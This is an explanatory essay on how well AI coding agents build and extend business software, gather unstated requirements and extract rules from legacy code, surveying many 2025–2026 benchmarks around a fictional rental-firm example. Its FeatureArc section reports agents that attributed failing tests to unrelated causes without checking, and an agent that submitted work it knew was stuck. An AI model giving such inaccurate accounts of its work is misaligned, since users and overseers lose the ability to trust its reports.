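Until 23 November 2026, an application passed a test if 90% of the steps succeeded. Krishnan explains that this threshold reflected how often human testers agreed with one another. But under that rule, a program could charge Alder Roofing $800, fail step 4 and still pass. Since then, every step has had to succeed.

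The grader makes mistakes too. In a trial on 18 applications, the AI grader that Tran and colleagues used agreed with human testers on 86% of steps, while the humans agreed with each other on 89% to 94%. Another model tested as the grader agreed with the humans only 36% of the time. In November, Vals AI introduced a newer grader and a second model that reviews the screenshots and other evidence before a failure counts.

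### The scores in March and December 2026

The costs below are what the model's provider charges for building one application.

| Model | Date | Steps needed to pass a test | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March | 90% | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 December | All | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3 December | All | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 minutes |
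| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 3 December | All | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |

The year's progress was probably greater than the 21.7-point rise from 61.8% to 83.5%, because the pass rule changed in between. When Vals AI switched to the new rule, it regraded applications that models had already built, so any change in score came from the grading alone. All the scores fell, even though the new procedure also removed some faulty tests and false failures. GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore probably score below 61.8% today.

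The cheapest model in the table costs about 1/38 as much as the best one and scores nine points lower. With either model, the cost of a first version is negligible compared with a developer's weekly wages.

A score of 83.5% means that about one test in six still fails, but the failures may not be spread evenly across applications. In March, many of the leading model's applications passed nearly every test, and many others passed almost none. Only 8.8% of the applications from the top five models passed every test. Vals AI notes that even in December, no model consistently delivered applications that passed every test.

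Business tools were the hardest group in March. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 52% of the tests for them, compared with 77% for personal applications, and the averages for all 16 models were 19% and 43%. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored much lower on applications that needed both payments and email (30%) than on those that needed neither (71%), though only seven of the scored applications needed both.

Tran and colleagues sorted the failures of all 16 models in applications that had at least started:

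| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| A feature in the specification is missing | 46.7% |
| Users cannot sign up, log in or get the right role | 20.4% |
| The program blocks an action that it should allow | 14.8% |
| Screens or navigation do not work | 6.0% |
| Wrong data or faulty logic behind the screens | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The 1.9% figure is probably too low, though it is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will apply a rule correctly once it has the rule. If the page for late returns is missing, the late charge can't be checked, and the old pass rule let some wrong amounts through. The most common reason for a blocked action was a badly written policy on a database table, and a rule about who may waive a charge could be implemented as a table policy.

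Other similar tests give lower scores. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) drew tasks for 15 applications from real use of AI building tools and counted a result only if it was fully correct on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42%. Both had passed a little over half of the individual tests on Vibe Code Bench in March.

Agents scored far lower still in *VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, which has 109 tasks from two real backend projects (software that runs behind the screens users see). The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 36% on repairing bugs and under 3% on building from scratch. The model's age can't explain these low scores, because GPT-5.5 is newer than the model that scored 61.8%. Two projects are a small sample, but the results are a good reason not to read 83.5% as the rate at which agents can build software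 in general.

### Stricter ways to write the rules down

Programmers have long tried to make specifications more exact than ordinary prose. One method is Gherkin, a format that states rules as worked examples:

```
Given an ordinary customer rents a machine at $200 a day
And the machine is due back on 6 March
When the customer returns it on 10 March
Then the late charge is $900
```

Another is a domain model, which lists the things a system keeps records of and how they relate, much as the rental firm's three tables do. In *LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs different combinations of these and had them write the business logic of three existing systems. Each LLM had one attempt per run, with no feedback.

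Adding a domain model, or a list of the functions that software tools generate from one, raised the pass rate well above that of prose alone. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 43.5% with prose to 79.2% with Gherkin examples and the list of functions. But the gains were erratic, and on the same system Gherkin with a domain model scored only 25.7%. On average, replacing the prose with Gherkin made the results slightly worse, so the gains probably didn't come from stating the rules more exactly.

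The errors suggest that the extra material helped at least partly because it gave the model the names of existing functions. Nearly half of the errors (49%) were calls to functions that did not exist, and another 20% were mismatched data types. Only 11.5% were failures to enforce a constraint in the specification. Feng and colleagues estimate that ordinary code-checking tools could detect more than 70% of the failures. An agent that runs its code would also encounter many of them on its own.

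Companies also write business logic in languages that are scarce in AI training data. SAP sells software for running a company's operations, and its customers adapt it in SAP's own language, ABAP. Little ABAP code is public. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 180 ABAP tasks in August and September 2025. After each failed attempt, the model received the error message from the SAP system or from the tests. GPT-5 solved 19% of the tasks on the first try and 77% after five rounds of feedback. Most of its errors were syntax errors, which the SAP system reports.

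This is only modest evidence about business software, because 164 of the 180 tasks were general programming exercises translated into ABAP. The other 16 involved SAP database tables, and GPT-5 eventually solved about 68% of those. The models are also several generations old. Still, the unfamiliar language was only a small obstacle once the model received feedback on its errors.

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It tested seven models on 18 domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of work, such as querying a database, designing chips or describing molecules. The models produced valid code 31% of the time and code that did what the task required only 12% of the time. The choice of language explained 77% of the variation in correct results, and the choice of model explained 8%.

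Zhou and colleagues also scored each language for "knowledge demand", based on how much specialist terminology and how many special functions its programs use. Languages with a higher knowledge demand tended to have a lower share of correct programs (r = −0.51). This is weak evidence that domain knowledge limits AI, because the correlation rests on only 18 languages and none of the seven models was among the best available. Zhou and colleagues make no causal claim. The language for describing robot behaviour also went against the trend, with a low knowledge demand and a success rate below 1%.

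This knowledge is also public. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models documentation, examples and error messages for five of the languages, the share of correct results rose by 16 percentage points on average. A company could do the same for ABAP or any other published language, but it could not provide the senior clerk's rule about Sundays until somebody had written it down.

### Adding to an application that already exists

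A line-of-business application changes for as long as the company uses it. The rental firm might start with bookings, add late charges the next year and then add framework agreements. Each addition has to work with the earlier code. Zhong and colleagues found that models add a feature to a sound existing program more easily than they build one from scratch. But seven of their nine models did worse when they had to extend their own code, because the errors compounded.

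In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with newer models. They took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided each into two to ten stages, following the order of the original development. At every stage, the agent received written requirements, including the exact names and error messages to use. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent never learned whether it had passed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed the first stage 83.6% of the time and completed 49.3% of the features. Across all ten agents, the figures were 62.7% and 28.5%.

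Most of that drop is compounding. As long as everything had gone right so far, the Opus agent passed each further stage 79.2% of the time. The chance of getting through three stages without an error is then

```
0.836 × 0.792 × 0.792 = 0.52
```

and for four stages it is 0.42. The features had 3.6 stages on average, so a result of 49.3% is about what one would expect. Agents did not get worse at later stages if the earlier ones were sound.

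After an error, however, the agents almost never recovered. They met the next stage's new requirements 70% of the time after a success and 23% of the time after a failure. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error.

The agents' own tests were a weak guide to whether their code worked. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, its code passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 53% of the time, compared with 45% when its own tests were failing. In most of the failing cases, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older fault, and it rarely checked.

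An agent bases its tests on its own reading of the specification, so a misreading can end up in both the code and the test. If it wrongly concludes that Alder Roofing loses the grace day, it will write code that charges $1,200 and a test that expects $1,200. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The specification stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 of these cases and implied it in another 12.

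This may also explain why feedback improved the ABAP results so much. Wallraven and colleagues' tests came from people who already knew the right answers. But when Pan and colleagues let GPT-5.2 revise its work once using generated tests, its functional score fell from 41.8% to 37.7%.

Many of the projects in FeatureArc are technical, such as AI tools and cloud infrastructure. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary business software. It covers 32 web applications, each built through ten successive requests worded as a user would word them. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.694 out of 1 on a scale that allows for users who give up after a poor result. It did best on tests of earlier features and somewhat worse on tests of new ones. Every model did worst on tests in which a new feature had to work with an old one. Weaker models sometimes gave each page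 its own copy of the data. At the rental firm, someone who added a customer on one screen would then not find her on the next.

Fable 5 completely failed 8.4% of the tests, compared with 13.4% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its programs crashed far less often, but they displayed wrong values about as often as Opus 4.8's. Wrong values caused 21% of Fable 5's failures and 12% of Opus 4.8's, or 1.8% and 1.6% of all tests. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 displayed wrong values in 4.8% of tests. For a company that sends out invoices, wrong values are the failure to worry about, because the program looks finished.

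### Who could fix the remaining failures

The second premise holds up well for the first version of a small application, but less well for years of unattended changes. Whether the remaining failures keep developers employed depends on who can find and fix them.

Anyone who uses the program can see that a feature is missing or that nobody can log in. The branch manager could report the problem in plain words and let the agent try again. The benchmarks for building and extending web applications do not allow this. In FeatureArc, agents that noticed an earlier error repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so a person who only points out the faulty screen might get many of these failures fixed.

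Spotting a wrong late charge requires somebody who knows the right one. That could be a developer who has learned the rule or, equally, the senior clerk. She doesn't need to know how to program to read the Gherkin example above, or to write another for a rental that runs over a Sunday.

The browser agent that grades the application performs one step at a time, so it would also miss a fault that let two branches book the same excavator at once. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't cover security or whether another programmer could maintain the code. A developer who knows to check for such things is still useful, even when the specification includes every business rule.

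Krishnan writes that a score of 100% on Vibe Code Bench would indicate that anyone could call on a team of software engineers at a fraction of the cost. That would be true for anyone who can write a complete specification, but people rarely start with one as thorough as those in the benchmark, which professionals reviewed over several rounds. Wang and colleagues examined 8,728 coding sessions at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that users sent a follow-up message in 43.5% of them. About half of the first follow-ups added a constraint or clarified a requirement.

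## Finding unstated rules by asking the client

A user's follow-up message often contains a rule that she could have stated at the start if asked. Software engineers use the term "requirements elicitation" for finding out what a client needs, and they do much of it in interviews about how the business operates and what the program should do. The third premise of the argument for developers' jobs is that AI lacks the knowledge behind the rules and cannot easily get it. This premise is easiest to test on rules that somebody can state when asked, such as the rental firm's day of grace.

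### Why clients leave things out

Clients leave out much of what they know because it seems obvious. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes that experts omit what they consider common sense, and that people cannot consciously reflect on some of what they know about their work. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, add that experts may become less aware of their thinking as their skill grows, and can report only what comes to mind at the time. So the rental firm's senior clerk may not mention Sundays until someone asks about a weekend rental.

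Good questions don't solve every problem. *Mitigating Risks* also lists clients who describe solutions instead of problems, departments that compete with each other, and requirements that change while the analyst is collecting them. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, likewise found trouble with unstable requirements. Brooks and *tl;dr* (2024) both point out that clients may also need to try a program before they can say what they want.

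*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge is a particular problem for language models. If nobody wrote a need down, it is unlikely to be in the training data, so a model will probably do badly on questions about it. That is a good reason not to let a model guess an unwritten rule, such as how the firm treats Sundays, but the model can still ask the client about it.

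### One hundred jobs from Upwork

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from past software jobs on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read each client's initial request and the messages that followed, and identified a total of 512 requirements that mattered for delivery. Two reviewers with industry experience then cross-checked the tasks.

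Each task has four steps:

1. The coding agent receives the incomplete request and a folder of files, which may include some starter code. It can inspect the files but cannot build anything yet.
2. It questions a simulated client, played by another AI model that has the complete requirements. The agent may ask as many questions as it likes. If it asks for everything at once, the client replies by asking which part of the work it wants to discuss.
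3. A supervisor model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.
4. The agent decides when it has asked enough, then builds the software without any further contact. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers written questions about the requirements. This shows whether a failure came from misunderstanding the client or from writing faulty code.

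GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the highest score of the nine models. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, scores too close to rank with only 100 tasks. The lowest score was 39%. Astra's questions and code cost $5.39 per task on average.

### How much asking helped

Li and colleagues tested two of the cheaper models under three conditions: no client contact, the usual questions, and the complete requirements from the start.

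| Model | Measure | No contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Requirements met | 38% | 83% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Requirements met | 36% | 78% | 91% |

For Luna, missing information accounts for the 69 points between 6% and 75%, and asking recovered 43 of them. The same calculation for both models gives the share of the gap that asking closed:

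```
GPT-5.6 Luna:    (49 − 6) / (75 − 6)  =  43 / 69  =  62%
GLM-5.3 Flash:   (39 − 5) / (71 − 5)  =  34 / 66  =  52%
```

Luna still failed 51 of the 100 tasks after asking the client questions. Complete requirements would have removed about 26 of those failures, so its questions had missed something or it had misunderstood the answers. The other 25 remained even with complete requirements. Most of these were probably coding failures, since Luna scored 93% on the written questions about the complete requirements. Flash's 61 failures split similarly, into 32 and 29. These splits are approximate, and the 95% confidence interval for Luna's 26 points runs from 14 to 37.

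The tasks-passed figures are lower than the requirements-met figures because a task has about five requirements and the software must meet them all. If Luna met each requirement 83% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 0.83⁵, or 39%, of the tasks. It passed 49% because failures tended to occur in the same tasks. Many of the failed programs were therefore mostly right, and a client still available might have been able to get the remaining fault fixed.

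The agents' main weakness in the interviews was stopping too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the others from partial answers and the files. When the client fully disclosed a requirement, the agents usually understood it. Only 3% to 6% of their later answers about these requirements were wrong, though up to 15% were incomplete.

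When the agents could keep asking questions while they coded, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that each new answer could overturn an earlier assumption, and that the models then confused old assumptions with current requirements. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with the stronger models.

### Simulated and real clients

The simulated client made mistakes even though it had all the requirements in front of it. Its supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. About 300 of those, or 7% of all replies, were wrong in the first draft, and the client then corrected most of them. The owner of a rental firm has no supervisor, so her mistakes would go straight into the program.

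Real clients also contradict themselves and change their minds. Li and colleagues kept only the final version of any requirement that clients had changed in the original jobs, so the simulated client never changed one. In the real conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, and an agent that must ask all its questions before it starts building might never learn about them from a real client.

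The way the requirements were chosen probably makes the test easier too. Li and colleagues took them from what clients and freelancers had written to each other, including what the context implied, so a rule that neither side alluded to could not become one of the 512. Rules like the one about Sundays are the most likely to be missing for this reason.

In other ways the test may be harder than real work. A real client asked about late returns may go on to mention Sundays, while the simulated one answers only what the question covers. Some requirements are also technical details that a rental clerk would never care about. In one failed task, Luna's program returned an empty result for one kind of malformed input instead of reporting an error.

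Upwork, which co-wrote the study, has a commercial interest in whether clients still need freelancers. It has published the tasks and tests so others can check them. The study has no human baseline. Freelancers were paid for the original jobs, but nobody ran their software through these acceptance tests, so we don't know whether a typical freelancer would score above or below 67%.

### Whether agents notice that they should ask

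SWE-Clar instructed its agents to ask about anything unclear. Without such instructions, an agent has to notice for itself that something is missing, and early agents rarely did. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten each of 500 detailed reports of software problems to a vague summary. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full report.

The models almost never asked questions unless the instructions encouraged them to. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague reports when told that it could ask if something was unclear, and about 18% when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the wording. Yet when the instructions made questions compulsory, Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. It inspected the code first and asked only about what it could not find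 there.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", but "quick" was not defined. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of the gaps.

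An agent could fill more gaps by asking about everything, but its users would soon tire of that. Trinh and colleagues therefore scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

```
precision = questions that hit a gap / all questions asked
recall    = gaps filled / all gaps

Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

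In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. OpenAI's models tended to act confidently on wrong assumptions, while Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. On 5 December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These are probably the shares of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 is listed at 38.3%, compared with about 24% in April, so the testing has probably changed as well. But even on the current list, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6, and not far below the roughly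 85% that the best models could reach with complete information when Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks.

Training may explain part of this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for questions that identified missing information, and it improved on new tasks, including a kind it had not trained on. Since 200 of the 300 tasks are public, some developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Even so, the scores no longer support a general claim that agents do not know when to ask.

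In the April study, agents noticed gaps in database queries more often than in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because an undefined business term stands out, whereas ordinary programming usually has a common pattern to fall back on. The $800 late charge comes from such a pattern, so an agent may not realize it needs to ask about it. Opus 4.6 also spotted 61% of the gaps in the queries when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the request. So an agent that has looked through the rental firm's tables is likely to ask better questions than one that has read only the manager's sentence.

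Even a well-informed agent can fail if it loses track of the client's answers. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) adapted 75 coding tasks so that a simulated user started with a vague request and added requirements while reviewing the work. They modelled this user on experienced developers in real coding sessions, who tend to write short messages and correct details one at a time. Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks when given all the instructions at the start and 27% when they arrived gradually. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48% to 25%.

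Both models eventually addressed more than 90% of the user's goals on average, so they had received most of the information. Raghavendra and colleagues classified the failures of all five models they tested. About a third of the labels were for coding errors, and another third were for requirements the agent had been given earlier but never implemented. Only 14% were for misunderstandings or bad assumptions. An agent might do better if it wrote the client's answers into a specification and had the client check it before coding began.

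*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that better general reasoning did not reliably lead to better questions, and that performance dropped sharply as requests became more ambiguous. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that asking more questions is not enough, because the model must also combine the answers and adapt to different kinds of user.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

The agents' failures are weaker evidence that developers will keep this work if human analysts also miss many requirements. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews with students who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. It made about as many common interviewing mistakes as trained students had made in an earlier study. With the better of two prompts, it drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. Korn and colleagues give no such percentages for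 human interviewers. The students playing the owners had also just read a description of their roles, so they had little tacit knowledge for GPT-4o to uncover.

Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o part of a real interview, had it write the next question, and compared its questions with those of four students who had at least two years' experience as software engineers. Raters judged GPT-4o's questions to be no worse than the students' in relevance, clarity and informativeness, and better when its prompt described common mistakes to avoid. But nobody asked the interviewees GPT-4o's questions, so the study can't show whether they would have uncovered more.

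*Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025) reports that evaluators found an AI model's requirements closer to what they wanted than a human expert's. The model and the expert both worked under a time limit. Hymel and Johnson work for Crowdbotics, a software company. By contrast, *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that models in free-form chats often struggle to uncover implicit requirements and begin with generic questions.

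These comparisons suggest that AI was about as good as a trained student at short interviews, and the models have improved since. They provide little evidence of how AI compares with an analyst who spends weeks at a company, watches the counter on a busy Saturday and knows which clerk to ask.

### Questions for the rental firm

A good interviewer could uncover most of the rental firm's rules in an afternoon. To find the harder ones, they would need to ask about a specific case rather than in general terms.

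| What the program needs to know | A question that would reach it | What the firm could answer |
|---|---|---|
| One day of grace, then 1.5 times the daily rate | How do you work out the charge for a late return? | The manager knows the rule |
| Whether a late customer keeps the grace day | A machine is due on the 6th and comes back on the 10th. What is the bill? | $900, so the customer keeps it |
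| Framework customers pay no late charge | Does every type of customer pay this? | The manager knows the exception |
| The $500 limit on waivers | Who can reduce or cancel a charge? | The manager knows the limit |
| No changes after invoicing | What happens if someone finds a mistake after the bill has gone out? | The manager knows the rule, but may not have an answer for late waivers |
| Sundays do not count as late days | A machine is due on Saturday and comes back on Monday. How late is it? | The senior clerk knows, but the manager may not |
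| Whether two $450 waivers on one rental break the limit | Can a clerk waive part of a charge twice? | The firm has not decided |

An agent could think of all these questions. The customers table has a customer-type column, which is a clue that some types may get different treatment. Anyone who has written software that counts days knows to ask about weekends, and a model trained on a lot of such software can ask too. The third premise is therefore weak for rules that somebody at the firm can state. AI may not know these rules beforehand, but it can learn many of them by asking, as a developer also has to do.

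The agent still has to reach the right person, whereas the benchmarks use one simulated client who knows everything. At the rental firm, the manager might answer the Saturday question with "two days", while the senior clerk would say "one". Korn and colleagues' interviewer sometimes asked who else it should speak to, but tended to skip that question when the person seemed short of time. A developer who already knows the senior clerk has an advantage, though the firm could give the agent a list of people to interview.

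The interviewer has found that the firm still has to make a rule for the two $450 waivers. An agent can describe the case and set out the options, but someone with authority over the branches has to choose one.

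## Finding rules in a company's code, documents and records

An agent can also learn some of the rental firm's rules without asking anyone, by reading the firm's existing code, documents and records. How much this weakens the third premise depends heavily on the kind of source.

### Tax, payroll and benefits rules

Public rules are the easiest to test because anyone can look them up and experts can work out the right answers. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) tested AI models on 51 fairly simple US tax returns, with all the information they needed. The best models got fewer than a third right. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged who was eligible for what.

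In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark again in October 2026. They also had the models write a program from the official forms and instructions, then used the program to calculate the returns.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out each return itself | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| The same, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
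| The model writes a program in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| It then revises the whole program, using sample returns | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |
| It instead revises only the faulty parts | 100% | 85% | 72.5% |

GPT-6 did far better at programming than at accounting. This is encouraging for business software because an agent only has to write the rule once, and the computer does the arithmetic.

In these programs, every calculated box on a tax form has its own small function. One box holds the deduction for state and local taxes, which has a cap. For 2025, the cap is $40,000 for most taxpayers, falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, and never drops below $10,000. For someone with an income of $550,000, it is

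```
40,000 − 0.30 × (550,000 − 500,000) = $25,000
```

Han and colleagues ran each program on sample returns with known answers for every box. If the value in a box was wrong, the model could rewrite the function for that box and try again. The final test used different returns, which accountants had written.

A program can score 100% even if a rule for a rare exception is missing or wrong. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the code's branches (the alternative paths it can take), and the sample returns exercised 44%. Han and colleagues also compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with a reference program. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found that Opus was wrong in six. In the remaining case, the reference program was wrong because it used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

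Even a table's column names can reveal a lot about standard rules. *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems* (Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from 2025 could calculate net pay from a table of 100 invented employees. One version had 41 columns, including several kinds of bonus, capped taxes and court-ordered deductions. From the column names alone, GPT-5 calculated net pay to within five cents for 85% of the employees, and with the formulas it did so for all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 got 22% right from the names and none when given more explanation, so GPT-5's result did not hold across models.

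Rules about public benefits are harder for models. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and in June the best model answered 71.7% of the questions correctly. SNAP rules change constantly, and how a model used its tools mattered more than its built-in knowledge. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports that models convert benefits policy into code more accurately when the logic is simple.

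Tax forms suit AI unusually well because the tax authority has already turned the law into numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary people. Few companies have done that for their own rules. But a developer whose expertise is calculating a standard tax now has little job protection, because the method is in a public manual that a model can turn into a program.

### Rules in company documents

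The rental firm's framework agreements and branch manual are private, but an agent with access can read them like any other text. Combining them with thousands of records is harder. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) tested this on mortgage applications, where a model has to match pay deposits to employers, flag large deposits and choose the right rule when several apply. In June, under conditions much like pasting the whole loan file into a chatbot, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in 77.1% of the fields correctly and GPT-5.5 76.8%.

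Agents that can run code do better. For *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) created a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. They put this data into simulated versions of common business software, such as Salesforce for sales and Zendesk for support, and gave agents read-only access to all of it.

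For 27 of the questions, either the question or a company document stated every rule needed for the answer. One asked what percentage of customers in each size class had an urgent ticket still open. To answer it, an agent had to match the customer list in one system with the tickets in another.

| Model | Correct without running code | Correct when able to run code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 25 of 27 |
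| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 25 of 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

(A dash means that Gruenbaum and colleagues did not run the test, to save money. Two weaker models got 8 and 0 with code.)

A short script can go through all 3,000 tickets, while a model without one has to read them in batches and keep count. With only one attempt per question, the four totals are too close to rank the models. They do show that strong agents can apply a company's rules to its data when somebody has written them down. The old program is the most obvious place to look for rules that no document states.

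### Extracting rules from an old program

Many banks, insurers and government agencies still rely on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 220 billion lines in use. The people who wrote these programs are retiring, and the code often contains undocumented rules.

Suppose that the rental firm's old program is in COBOL too, and calculates late charges like this:

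```
MOVE 0 TO LATE-CHARGE.
IF DAYS-LATE > 1
    COMPUTE LATE-CHARGE = (DAYS-LATE - 1) * DAILY-RATE * 1.5.
IF CUSTOMER-TYPE = "F"
    MOVE 0 TO LATE-CHARGE.
IF BRANCH-NO = 4 AND DAYS-LATE < 4
    MOVE 0 TO LATE-CHARGE.
```

"MOVE 0 TO" sets a value to zero, and "F" stands for a framework customer. The code includes the day of grace, the 1.5 rate and the framework exemption. It also shows that branch 4 charges nothing for a machine returned less than four days late, which nobody at the firm has mentioned.

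Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, divide the work of replacing such a program among four agents:

1. One agent reads the code, the settings and the database tables, and lists the rules it finds. Each entry has a description in plain English, the lines it came from, the data it uses, its effect and a confidence rating. The entry for branch 4 might read "Branch 4 waives the charge for returns under four days late".
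2. Another agent arranges the rules into a graph of operations, such as "calculate late charge", with the conditions that must hold before and after each one. A person can check the graph before any new code exists.
3. A third agent writes the new program from the graph.
4. The last agent tests the new program against the graph and sends any failures back for correction, up to three times.

Ahmed and Galib worked with a telecoms system that shows why the list is useful. When it was translated into a modern language, the new code ran without errors but dropped a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts.

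They tested the method on eight programs they had written for the purpose, seven for telecoms and one for banking, each 195 to 310 lines long. The programs contained 106 rules, 42 of which were only implied, for example by a default value or by how the program handled an error. On average, the agents found 92.3% of the rules in a program, but the new programs passed only 23% of the tests.

The 23% is poor evidence about current agents, because Ahmed and Galib mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Stronger models wrote better programs from a single prompt than through the four steps, though their scores were also low. The 92.3% may be too high, because GPT-4o drafted the answer key and a person then edited it, so rules that language models tend to overlook could be missing from the key too.

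Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I Code*, ran a larger test of a similar tool on real code, 3.4 million lines at a financial company. Ordinary software first traced how the programs called each other and where each piece of data went. A language model then turned those facts into rules in plain English, each linked to the code behind it, and analysts accepted or corrected them. Experts agreed with 93% of the rules in a sample.

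| | Experts alone | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 10,886 | 3,320 |
| Errors | 5,492 | 5,950 |

*Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code and PL/I Code* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025) presents a tool for this work on the website of EPAM, a software services company. Compared with experts working alone, the tool saved about 70% of the hours and made 8% more errors. The saving is probably less exact than it looks, because the experts' hours work out at almost exactly 312.5 lines an hour for every kind of program, which suggests that the rate was assumed rather than measured. Kalohia also has an interest in the result.

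In another study, *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 describe parts of a COBOL credit card program. Experts accepted 22 of the 30 descriptions in the results. The others left out things such as unusual cases, data checks and the handling of file errors. These omissions are worrying because they include exceptions. A description of the rental program with the same weakness would include the 1.5 rate but omit branch 4.

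Newer models would probably omit less. Models seem better at reading COBOL than at writing it, and extracting rules only requires reading. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specifically for COBOL, which correctly translated 84% of test programs from COBOL into Java but only 35% from Java into COBOL.

### Intended, obsolete or mistaken

Finding the line about branch 4 doesn't settle what to do with it. Here are three ways it could have got there:

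- The manager of branch 4 promised local farmers some leeway at harvest time, and the firm still honours the promise.
- Roadworks cut the branch off for a few weeks in 2011. Somebody added the line as a temporary measure and forgot to remove it.
- A programmer meant to exempt a type of customer with the number 4, and typed the wrong field name.

The code would be identical in all three cases. Even a more capable model could not identify the right one from these lines, because they differ in what people at the firm wanted. A comment, an old email or a change log from the week of the roadworks might contain a clue, but otherwise someone at the firm has to explain.

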